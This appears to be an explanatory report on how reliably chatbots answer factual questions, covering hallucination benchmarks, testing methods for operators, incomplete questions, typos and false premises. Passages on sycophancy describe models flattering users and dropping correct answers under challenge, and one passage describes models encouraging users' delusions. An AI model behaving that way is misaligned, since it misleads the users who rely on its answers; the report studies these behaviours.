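Scores have risen a great deal since then. On the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between the two, about 12%, is the share of wrong answers. Fable failed to get 21% of the questions right, and 12 out of 21 is a hallucination rate of about 57%. (Both published scores are whole numbers, so the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

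On its "Max" setting, Fable gave correct or wrong answers to 91% of the questions, so its coverage is at least that high. Its selective risk is 12% or 13%, depending on how many answers were partial. On the next two settings down, accuracy falls to 78% and 77%, and the share of wrong answers is about 13%.

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Even if they got nothing right, they would answer only about 4% of all questions wrongly, so that is the upper limit. Their net scores give a lower limit. Third place has a net score of 64, and neither Gemini model is in the top three. A model with an accuracy of A percent and a hallucination rate of 4% has a net score of A − 0.04 × (100 − A), which stays at or below 64 only if A is no more than about 65. Each Gemini model therefore leaves at least about 35% of the questions without a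 correct answer, and 4% of 35% is 1.4%. This means each model answers between about 1.4% and 4% of all questions wrongly, compared with 12% for Fable.

LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. Of the questions it can't get right, it declines or partly answers the other 92%. That is good behavior, but the rate doesn't measure how many questions the model can get right.

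Results for an older small model show how far the measures can diverge. The table compares Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5, both tested on the first version of the benchmark, with Fable 5.2. The last column leaves out partial answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers overall | Wrong among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 13% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
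| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |

Haiku could answer very few of its questions, and more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with roughly one in eight of Fable's. Its hallucination rate was still less than half of Fable's because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer. Fable's questions were harder, so the comparison, if anything, favors Haiku.

Which model suits a chatbot depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose Gemini 4 Argon gets half of the questions right, and so about 2% wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, Fable scores 79 − 12k per 100 questions and Gemini scores 50 − 2k. Fable's score is higher when k is below 2.9. For a research assistant whose users check what they find, k is probably low and Fable is the better choice. For a chatbot that tells people about drug doses or the deadline for an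 appeal, one wrong answer could easily outweigh three right ones. Gemini is the better choice there, provided that staff or a search system takes over the questions it declines. Jackson and colleagues suggest something similar for models that have little knowledge but can detect the gaps, since these models can pass questions on to external tools.

An overall score may also hide differences between subjects. In the 2025 results, the top models in the six fields came from three different companies, so the law scores are more useful to a law firm than the overall score.

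### Why version 1.1 removed questions

Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 in October 2026. It removed "saturated" questions, which so many models answer correctly that the questions no longer help tell models apart. Most models now score lower, although they haven't changed.

The change affects some measures more than others. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. If the benchmark drops 20 of the questions it got right, its accuracy falls from 60% to 50% and its net score from 40 to 25. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate is calculated only from questions the model didn't get right. Comparing a 2025 score with a December 2026 score without allowing for this understates the real improvement.

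Benchmark scores can also be inflated if the questions end up in training data. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private, so a model that had trained on the public ones should do better on those. Leaked questions don't seem to be inflating the results. Across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on public questions than on private ones, and the two scores were almost perfectly correlated.

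### Right once and right every time

Each model answers each AA-Omniscience question once. Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times on a sample of models and found that the overall score barely changed. Individual answers could still vary, because a model may get one question wrong only on the first run and another wrong only on the second, and the two changes would cancel out.

Google DeepMind built a test of how reliably chatbots answer easy questions, Humanity's First Exam, and released it on 24 November 2026. It covers material such as school arithmetic, reading comprehension and simple logic (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). A model gets credit for a question only if it is right on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with a perfect record on 92.4% of the families of questions. When one correct attempt was enough, the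 top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%.

The error rate for a single answer is probably far lower than 7.6%, the gap between 92.4% and 100%. A chatbot that is right 99% of the time on a question has only about a 90% chance of being right ten times in a row (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). An operator whose users ask the same question thousands of times a month will still see those rare failures, though a staff member who tries the question once will usually miss them.

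### Testing chatbots as the public meets them

Most benchmarks test a model on its own, but the public uses a finished chatbot, which has a system prompt, often has web search, and changes with unannounced updates. Testing the finished chatbot is slower, and a person usually has to grade the answers.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The trade site Disrupts, in *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*, puts the number of models at five. Full Fact's staff graded the answers by hand on factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, how current the information was, consistency across days and wordings, and civic responsibility,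 which includes balance on political questions.

Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. The most serious weakness was that chatbots sometimes presented outdated figures or policies as current, which matters to someone checking what benefits they are entitled to. Several also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, and in one of these a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Full Fact calls the picture "mixed", which is much milder than the headline in Disrupts.

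The benchmark is better for finding kinds of error than for estimating how common they are. Asking 22 questions every day for ten weeks would produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but if a chatbot has the wrong rule for Scotland, it may give the same wrong answer seventy times. Repeating the questions daily shows how much the answers change over time, but not how the chatbot would do on other questions.

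The choice of questions also matters. In a separate analysis in August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and royal quarrels. Several models repeated the misinformation, sometimes after Full Fact had published corrections. This is consistent with the earlier result, because chatbots can draw on plenty of reliable text about a long-running argument like voter ID but may have almost none about a fake image from last week.

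News is a hard subject for the same reason. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. They found that all four assistants routinely misrepresented the news, regardless of language or country. All four products have changed since then.

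The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, built a test called CitizenQuery-UK from questions about public services, such as what capital gains tax is. The quality of answers varied widely for every model it tested, with a "long tail" of poor ones. An average score would hide those poor answers, and a government body running a chatbot should probably worry about them more than the average.

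### How quickly results go out of date

Published error rates often describe models that few people still use. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,864 studies comparing language models and found that the typical model was 15.6 months old when the study appeared online. In 2026, more than two thirds of the evaluations used a model that was at least a year old. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) cites a paper from April 2026 that draws conclusions about generative AI in education from GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

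How much this matters depends on how fast the weaknesses disappear. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, it fitted a trend and estimated how much of the original effect was left by the end of that period. It called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

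Queen and Zou's main case study is invented references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented a reference, though some other models still invent them. Calling the 2023 finding "expired" would be a weak claim on its own, because the label allows a rate up to a fifth of the original, which is still 11%. Turner reads the detailed results as showing that the best models are at or close to zero.

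Models still invent names of software packages and make things up about specialized subjects, though less than they used to. These errors have lasted longer than related ones, which fits the theory that rare facts are the hardest to get right.

The evidence from published papers is less encouraging. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million research papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were to works that don't exist. Most of those papers must have been written with older models than the ones Queen and Zou found to be nearly free of made-up references. But the total also depends on how many people use chatbots to write papers and how many of them check the references, so the number of errors can rise even as the error rate per answer falls.

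Some coverage of the Stanford study was misleading. Gubailovsky (2026) reported on it in the Russian magazine *TechInsider* under a headline claiming that models no longer invent references but increasingly flatter users. This behavior is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. One form of it, praise that follows the user's stated preference, did increase. But 6 of the 11 findings on sycophancy and deception no longer held, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it. That tendency matters more for factual questions, and it has become much less common.

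Even a recent result for the right model may not last. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested whether chatbots encourage users' delusions, then repeated the test two months later through the same developer interface. The behavior had reversed completely. Although the paper didn't test factual accuracy, an operator who connects to a model in the same way has the same problem, because the model can change while its name stays the same.

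### A test for one's own chatbot

No public benchmark covers a particular library's opening hours or a particular insurer's policies, so an operator needs its own test. A few hundred questions are enough to make it useful.

The operator should draw the questions at random from the chatbot's logs, taking at most one per conversation, and remove personal details. Choosing questions because users complained about them would make the chatbot look much worse than it is. Questions that staff make up tend to be clearer and more complete than the ones users type, which makes the chatbot look better. The operator should test the finished chatbot, with its system prompt and documents in place, and start a new conversation for each question unless the question depends on earlier messages.

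A random sample may contain few questions that can't be answered, so the operator should add some, perhaps 50. A library testing its chatbot could ask how many people visited on a particular afternoon in 1987, if nobody kept a record. The chatbot should decline to answer. The operator should report the results for these questions separately, because otherwise the overall error rate would depend on how many of them the operator chose to add.

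The operator should next write the grading rules, before seeing any answers. Someone who knows the subject writes a reference answer to each question. The four grades from AA-Omniscience (correct, partially correct, wrong and not attempted) are a good starting point, but the rules also have to cover awkward cases. For most public services, a long answer with one false minor detail should count as wrong if a user could act on that detail. An outdated answer should count as wrong, whatever the cause. A request for missing information needs its own grade, since it is neither an answer nor a refusal.

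People can grade a few hundred answers in a day or two. An AI grader is faster, but the operator has to check it against a person, and overall agreement can hide many missed errors. Suppose a person finds 10 wrong answers among 100. The AI grader catches 6 of them and also marks 2 good answers as wrong. The two agree on 94 of the 100 answers, even though the grader missed 4 of the 10 errors. A grader that marked every answer as correct would still agree with the person on 90. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) therefore reports agreement with a human separately for each category. A person should check every answer that the AI grader marks as wrong and a random selection of the ones it passes.

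The result needs a confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck of the sample. Suppose the chatbot attempts 360 of 400 real questions and gets 18 of them wrong. Its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 5%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the two ends of the range:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of wrong answers in the sample (0.05), n is the number of attempted answers (360), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The range is 3.2% to 7.8%. If the chatbot also answers 6 of the 50 unanswerable questions instead of declining, its rate of answering them is 12%, with a range of about 6% to 24%. Halving the width of a range takes roughly four times as many questions. The formula also works when there are no errors, and 100 answers without a mistake are still compatible with an error rate of up to 3.7%.

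The formula assumes that every answer comes from a different question. Asking each of 360 questions five times is a good way to find unstable answers, but the 1,800 answers still count as a sample of 360. For the same reason, Full Fact's sample size is 22.

To compare two versions of a chatbot, the operator should give both the same questions and look only at those where the grade changed. Suppose a new version corrects 10 errors and introduces 4 new ones. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so the operator would need more questions before concluding that the new version is better.

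The questions and rules should then stay fixed, so that a change in the score reflects a change in the chatbot. The reference answers should still be updated, because opening hours and policies change. *Low-Cost Assays* describes tests of this kind that cost a few dollars or less per model, cheap enough to repeat with every new release. A model can also change without a new name, so it is sensible to run the test monthly even when the model seems unchanged.

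## How incomplete and complicated questions affect accuracy

A visitor who asks a library's chatbot "When do you close?" may have left out the branch, the day or both. The question is underspecified, meaning it lacks the information needed to determine a single answer. The chatbot can ask for the missing detail, list the possible answers, or guess what the visitor meant and answer that. If it guesses wrong, the visitor gets the wrong closing time, even if the chatbot accurately repeated a time from the library's list.

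Vague questions get worse answers, but it is harder to show that the vagueness causes this, because people may also ask vague questions about subjects that are already difficult. Three studies from 2026 tried to measure the effect. The largest only compared different questions, while the smallest asked the same model the same question with and without a key detail.

### Features of questions that go with errors

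Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, used GPT-4o to label 369,837 questions for 17 features that can confuse human readers, such as ambiguous words, negation and nested clauses. "Tell me about Tesla", for example, lacks specificity because the user could mean the company, its cars or its stock. A more specific request would be to summarize Tesla's earnings call for the last quarter of 2024 in five bullet points.

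GPT-4o then answered six paraphrases of each question. A question counted as safe if none of the answers contained a hallucination, borderline if one to three did, and risky if four or more did. Hallucinations were identified with an automatic score that gave a weight of 0.6 to an AI judge's verdict and a combined 0.4 to two measures of how closely the answer's wording matched the reference answer. Since the cutoff was 0.5, the AI judge's verdict settled every case.

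The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 30% risk means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. An odds ratio of 2.38 raises the odds to about 1.02, a probability of 51%, so the risk rises by much less than a factor of 2.38. The last column of the table applies each ratio to a question that would otherwise have a 30% chance of being risky.

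| Feature of the question | Odds ratio | Risk if it was 30% without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 | 51% |
| Clause complexity | 1.76 | 43% |
| Negation | 1.36 | 37% |
| Excessive details | 1.28 | 35% |
| Words like "it" or "that" that refer back to something | 1.24 | 35% |
| Rare words | 1.10 | 32% |
| Specialist subject | 1.00 | 30% |
| Answerability | 0.33 | 12% |

Clause complexity means that a question contains nested clauses, as in "Which regulators will, according to a memo that leaked, approve a product first if its trial succeeds?" Answerability means that a question has an answer someone could verify, which "Will Stock X crash next month?" does not.

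The questions that Watson and colleagues call "real-world queries" come from 13 test datasets, including quiz questions and school science exams, and are rather different from what people type into a chatbot. The study also tested only one model, which is now two years old.

The bigger problem is that the odds ratios are correlations, and some of these correlations hold almost by definition. If a question has no verifiable answer, a model has little chance of matching the reference answer. A vague question may have several right answers, and if the dataset lists only one, a correct answer to another reading of the question counts as a hallucination.

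To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers compared questions that were similar in their other features and came from similar datasets. In these comparisons, lack of specificity raised the chance that a question was risky by about 21 percentage points, and clause complexity raised it by about 10. They gave no estimate for answerability, because 93% of the questions were answerable and the rest were too different for a fair comparison. The adjusted figures are better evidence than the odds ratios, but two questions can match on all the other features and still differ in how obscure their subject is, which matters a great deal for a model that answers from memory.

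### Why longer questions looked safer

Longer questions and questions with more clauses had a lower risk of hallucination overall. This seems to contradict the finding on clause complexity, but Watson and colleagues suggest that the extra structure may supply helpful context.

The mix of tasks is probably a large part of the explanation. In some tests the model received a passage that contained the answer, and the researchers say their length measure covers both the question and its context. Questions with a passage would therefore count as long, and only 8% of them were risky, compared with 45% of open-ended questions, which came without a passage or a list of options. When all the questions are analyzed together, longer inputs can appear to reduce risk simply because they include the answer.

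The effect of question length on the risk of hallucination depended on the type of task. The risk rose sharply with length for open-ended questions but stayed low at every length for questions that came with a passage. Multiple-choice questions fell in between.

A date, a place or a full name narrows the question and should help. Irrelevant detail, such as a mention of last summer's trip to Italy before a request for a definition of mitosis, probably doesn't help, so neither "keep it short" nor "add more detail" is good advice for users. Missing detail mattered most in short, open-ended questions, which people often type into chatbots.

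### What questions leave out

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, divide underspecified questions into four types.

| What is undetermined | Example | What the user could add |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary component | What's the capital? | The country or region |
| The meaning of a word or name | When did the Giants last reach the playoffs? | The football team or the baseball team |
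| The perspective or level of detail | When did the First World War break out? | The political or the military sense |
| A standard or preference | Which smartwatches of 2023 are best? | What the watch has to be good at |

One question can belong to several types. In the question that gives the paper its title, "championship" could refer to several competitions, "richest" could mean revenue, profit or assets, and the question doesn't specify a date.

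The list in Su and Cardie (2026), *Knowing but Not Showing*, may be easier to use for reviewing a chatbot's logs, because most of its categories name the missing item. A question can leave unclear the time, the place, the version, the scope, the meaning of a phrase, or who or what a name refers to. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. The start date of *MasterChef Junior* in 2018 depends on whether the user means the American or the British series. Full Fact found the same problem with place in answers about rules that differ across the UK.

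Ambiguous questions look complete to the person who asks them. Su and Cardie drew 1,000 questions from a dataset built to study ambiguity. The dataset's annotators had found 575 of them ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 readings each.

Huang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-4B, to check 3,824 questions from four well-known test datasets for this flaw. It labeled 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, as underspecified, and 53% of those in FRAMES, whose questions require several facts. These shares are rough, because the model agreed with the existing labels on only 71% of one set of questions and with an expert's labels on 77% of another.

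Some of the questions the classifier flagged are complicated rather than incomplete. One asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a famous Hungarian composer born in 1811. The composer can only be Franz Liszt, so the question identifies the father well enough. It is hard for a chatbot mainly because it requires finding three facts in a row. The classifier's stated reason for flagging it was that historians disagree about what the father died of, which may also be true.

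### What happened when researchers completed the questions

GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the flagged questions than on the others in all four datasets. To find out whether missing information was responsible, Huang and colleagues had each model rewrite the flagged questions to make them complete, then had the other model answer them.

They scored the answers mainly with F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. If the reference is "Manchester City" and the model answers "Manchester City Football Club", the answer contains both reference words, but half of its words are extra, so F1 is 67%.

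| Dataset | GPT-4o, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Flash, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% → 57.3% | 38.8% → 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% → 51.8% | 41.2% → 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% → 83.6% | 76.0% → 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% → 41.6% | 37.1% → 46.5% |

Rewriting changed scores by between −1.6 and +20.3 points. The one decrease may come from how F1 treats wording, since an AI judge scored the same answers 3.3 points higher after rewriting.

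These gains are an upper bound, because the rewriting model had the correct answer. Sometimes it used the answer to add details the user had left out. For example, when asked which month came second in the Roman calendar, GPT-4o answered February, but the dataset's answer was April. The rewritten question specified the early Roman calendar, which began in March, and GPT-4o answered April.

In other cases the rewriter did part of the answering model's work or changed the question. It turned the vaccine question into one about typhoid, which left the answering model one fact to find instead of three. For the question about the richest club, the reference answer was "Manchester City" and GPT-4o had answered "Leicester City". The rewriter asked instead which club in the English Premier League had the highest revenue. But the English Championship is the division below the Premier League, and Leicester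 City, unlike Manchester City, has played there recently, so GPT-4o's answer arguably fits the user's words better than the reference does.

Huang and colleagues checked whether the rewritten questions gave away the answers by repeating words from them, and found little overlap. That check would miss the typhoid case, where the clue shares no words with the answer. In the experiment, many of these errors disappeared when someone who knew the answer improved the question. It is still unclear how many would have disappeared if the user had only filled in the missing detail.

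### Removing one detail from a question

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, took 142 complete questions and removed the referent, the person or thing that each question is about. For example, a question asking which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The correct answer to each question stayed the same. Since each model answered both versions, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the result. The researchers also registered their hypotheses and main analyses before scoring any answers, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterward.

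The May 2026 tests covered five open-weight models, whose files anyone can download: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super.

| Outcome | Complete question | Referent removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Clarification request or refusal | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Selective risk (wrong among attempted) | 39.1% | 52.0% |

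When the models answered an incomplete question, they were much more likely to be wrong. But they asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions, so the share of all prompts that ended in a wrong answer did not rise. Right answers fell by almost half, a loss that an operator who counts only wrong answers would miss.

The effect varied between models. Selective risk rose from 41.7% to 60.0% for Gemma 3 but only from 40.7% to 43.5% for Nemotron. All five sought clarification at similar rates, between 31.7% and 35.9%.

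The paired design can also be used to estimate how many errors the missing detail caused. The models gave about 245 wrong answers to incomplete questions. In 97 of these cases, the same model had answered the complete version correctly, so these count as user-induced errors. In nearly all the others, the model got the complete version wrong too. Completing the question would therefore have fixed about 40% of the errors. This estimate may be slightly too high, because in 20 cases a model got the complete version wrong and the incomplete one right, which suggests that luck played some part.

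Fourteen of the questions referred to answer options that the model wasn't given ("Which of the following..."), so even their complete versions were unanswerable. Without these questions, selective risk rose from 34.1% to 48.8%, a slightly larger increase than when they were included.

The result on wrong answers depends heavily on a correction to the scoring. The two people who scored the replies had marked most requests for clarification as wrong answers. They agreed closely with each other, so the usual consistency check didn't reveal the problem. After an AI-assisted review, the researchers relabeled 247 replies as abstentions, 238 of them to incomplete questions. Those 238 make up all but one of the clarification requests and refusals in the right-hand column of the table. Under the original labels, as many as 68% of the incomplete prompts could have counted as getting a wrong answer.

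The correction is sensible because a reply that asks which team the user means contains nothing false. The correction also follows the rules the researchers had registered, and they published the original label of every reply they changed.

The settings may also have made the models less likely to notice missing details in a question. The researchers used the lowest available reasoning setting on three models and turned reasoning off on the other two. The system prompt told every model to answer "accurately and concisely", which may discourage a model from asking questions or discussing its assumptions. A chatbot that reasons more and is told to ask about missing details might do better.

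### Whether wrong answers sound unsure

Sadi and colleagues looked for hedges, such as "I think" or "might", that the models added without being asked. They found none in 75.3% of the wrong answers, so the wording usually gave users no warning that the chatbot might be guessing. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used words like "definitely", and most of the rest were plain statements.

Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for answers without a hedge. Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. But they are a poor way to find errors, because an operator who had staff check every hedged answer would catch only about a quarter of the errors, and more than a third of the checked answers would be correct.

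The usual measure of how well hedging separates wrong answers from right ones is the AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less sure than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Hedging scored 0.56, on a scale where 1 is a perfect signal and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The models hedged their wrong answers slightly more often when the question was incomplete (27.3%) than when it was complete (22.3%), but the difference could be due to chance. Stating an assumption, as in "If you mean the main library", lets the user notice when it is wrong, but only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

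### Spelling and phrasing

Bad typing can lower accuracy even when a question contains all the necessary information. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice tests without changing their meaning, by adding typos and extra spaces, merging or splitting words, and dropping short common words. The most harmful of these changes lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning.

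These figures describe the worst change on each test, so a typo usually lowers accuracy by less. On the MMLU exam questions, typos alone lowered Claude's accuracy by about 2%. Paraphrasing the whole question lowered Claude's accuracy by 0.4 points on average, but lowered GPT-5's by 5.7. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude more accurate overall, but it reduced the average loss from altered wording only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Each test ran only once, so some of the differences may be random.

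Other tests had similar results. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), heavy keyboard typos in French questions lowered six models' scores by between 0.9 and 4.0 points, and larger models generally lost less. Arithmetic may be more sensitive to such errors. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 math word problems fell from 90% to 70% after researchers swapped letters in the text.

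Capital letters and punctuation matter much less. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well models sort users' requests by purpose, which many chatbots do before they answer. Typing everything in lowercase had no measurable effect, and leaving out punctuation had almost none. Typos reduced accuracy the most, though the amount depended on the model. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate on clean text but lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B did. An operator should therefore leave users' spelling mistakes in the test questions.

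### The user's language and identity

The language of a question can affect whether the answer is true. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 models on 54 factual questions at middle and high school level and found that they answered less truthfully in other languages than in English. The test was small and the models date from 2024, so the result isn't a useful estimate of the size of the gap, but it does give operators a reason to test a chatbot in each language it serves.

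Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tried to find out which features of second-language English writing affect chatbots' replies. They had a model translate real Chinese prompts into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. An AI judge rated the replies on a five-point scale.

Fluency had several components, each with four levels. Moving up one level on a component raised the rating by 0.04 to 0.14 points, so moving from the bottom level to the top would add 0.12 to 0.42 points if every step has the same effect. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their replies, but weak content, organization or vocabulary in the prompt led to the same weaknesses in the reply.

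The tasks involved writing, such as drafting a message, so the ratings don't measure factual accuracy. But they do suggest that correcting a user's spelling would solve only a small part of the problem. A prompt with weak content may also leave out information.

Sadi and colleagues tested whether a user's stated identity changes a chatbot's answers. They asked 50 harmless medical questions with no introduction, and again with the user presented as a patient, physician or pharmacology researcher. Stating any identity made the answers about 45% longer, and physicians and patients got answers of similar length. They didn't measure whether the longer answers were more accurate.

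Sadi and colleagues also asked 50 safety questions, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia, and found that a claim of expertise did not make the models drop their warnings. Warnings appeared in 90.8% of answers to anonymous users, 94.4% of those to physicians and 89.6% of those to researchers. More worrying is a 2026 paper they cite by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, which found that models answer less accurately for users who seem less educated or less proficient in English.

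### What is known about the newest models

The best evidence on models from late 2026 comes from a narrow subject, Indian mutual funds. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the returns of the HDFC Flexi Cap Fund. Investors can hold the fund directly or through a distributor who takes a commission. Over the same three years, the direct plan returned 14.72% a year and the distributor plan 13.97%. Both numbers are correct, but only one applies to any given holding.

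The researchers gave eleven current models labeled figures for two plans and asked questions that didn't specify which plan the user meant. Other questions didn't specify whether the investor had paid in once or every month. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol addressed the missing detail in every answer that was counted. Across all eleven models, 149 of 713 answers chose one interpretation without saying so, and five models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, gave 140 of those. When models chose how the investor had paid in without saying so, they always assumed a single payment, even though the user had written about "investing" since 2021.

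An unstated choice like this isn't strictly a hallucination, because the number is real. The answer would pass a check against the source but could still mislead the user.

The two best results warrant caution. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also served as the graders, and the study counted only answers on which they agreed. GPT-6.1 Sol did less well when it received a single figure with an unclear label, such as "growth" for a change in a fund category's total assets. It was wrong in 38 of 126 such cases, though four other models were wrong in 99 to 113. The study was designed to show how these errors arise, so its rates are not estimates for ordinary use.

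Newer models can also look up a missing detail themselves. In another part of the study, the right answer depended on a fact about the investor, such as whether they lived in India, and the models had a tool for reading the investor's profile. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash used the tool without being told to and were right in all 20 runs. When the researchers removed the investor's residency from the profile, the older Gemini 3.1 Pro assumed in all 20 runs that the investor was an Indian resident and never mentioned that this detail was missing.

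Small changes in wording may still cause errors in the newest models, but the evidence is indirect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the Google DeepMind test of easy questions, includes four versions of each task with different names, clause order or layout. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they got every version right on every try for an average of only 85.8% of the tasks. The lower figure reflects ordinary variation between tries as well as rewording, and 73% of all wrong answers in the study came from problems with reading images.

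The figures for questions answered from memory come from models other than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to those two. Watson and colleagues used GPT-4o, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Sadi and colleagues tested no proprietary models.

Models' willingness to ask for clarification may have changed the most. Su and Cardie found that models up to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 asked a clarifying question on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions, although most could recognize the ambiguity when asked to judge it. The open-weight models that Sadi and colleagues tested asked or declined on about a third of incomplete questions, and the two most careful models in the mutual fund study always addressed the missing detail. But the gaps in the questions also became easier to see. "Who played Annie?" reads like a complete question,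 "Of which tribe was this chief?" is obviously missing something, and a table with two labeled plans shows the model what the user left out. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from the questions rather than the models.

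## False premises, user pressure and impossible requests

A clear, complete question can still lead a model to a false answer. One test question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. No country had such a plan, but a model answered that Italy was ready to send its Carabinieri under a confidential agreement between President Macron and Prime Minister Meloni. It named the plan "Colère" (Rage) and cited *Le Monde*.

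Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) used the question in *Phare*, a benchmark from Giskard, a company that sells AI testing. They based such questions on satirical websites and ironic or misleading forum posts, which may well be in a model's training data.

### Why a model can reject a claim and still build on it

If a user asks "Is it true that Italy will send police to France?", the model can answer no. The test question instead assumes the claim is true and asks only for the name of a country. A correct reply has to reject the question, and probably few questions in the training text get that kind of reply. The model is therefore likely to name a country, even if it would have answered the direct question correctly.

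In *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, Berenstein (2025) reports that, in separate tests, reasoning models were better than other models at refuting a falsehood the user stated outright, but had no statistical advantage when a leading question presupposed one. Reasoning seems to help much more when the user presents a claim to be checked than when nothing in the question prompts a check.

Berenstein also found little or no improvement in resistance to hallucination from GPT-4o to GPT-5, or from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Models that users preferred in head-to-head comparisons tended to be more accurate on plain factual questions but hardly any better at resisting false premises, possibly because people prefer a model that doesn't contradict them.

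Results from September 2026 look much better. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 questions with false premises, such as one that assumed traffic lights detect waiting cars by weight (they use electromagnetic sensors that detect metal). GPT-5.6 Terra failed to correct the premise in its first reply to 2 questions, Claude Sonnet 5 to 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to 8. The small open model Olmo3-7b-Instruct failed on 37.

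These rates probably don't apply to invented news. The questions come from a dataset published in 2022, so the models may have trained on them. Plenty of text also explains how traffic lights work, while there may be no written correction of the Carabinieri story. Full Fact's finding that several chatbots repeated false claims then circulating online also suggests that the rates don't apply to news of this kind.

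### Confident users and persistent ones

A user can also state the falsehood and insist on it. Le Jeune and colleagues tested 17 models with false or controversial claims worded in different tones, from "Could it be true that..." to "I firmly believe that...". Ten were significantly worse at rejecting the claims when the user sounded confident, and accuracy fell by up to 15%. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), an earlier account of the same tests, gives "I'm 100% sure that..." and "My teacher told me that..." as examples of wording that had this effect. Anthropic's models and the largest versions of Meta's Llama resisted the effect.

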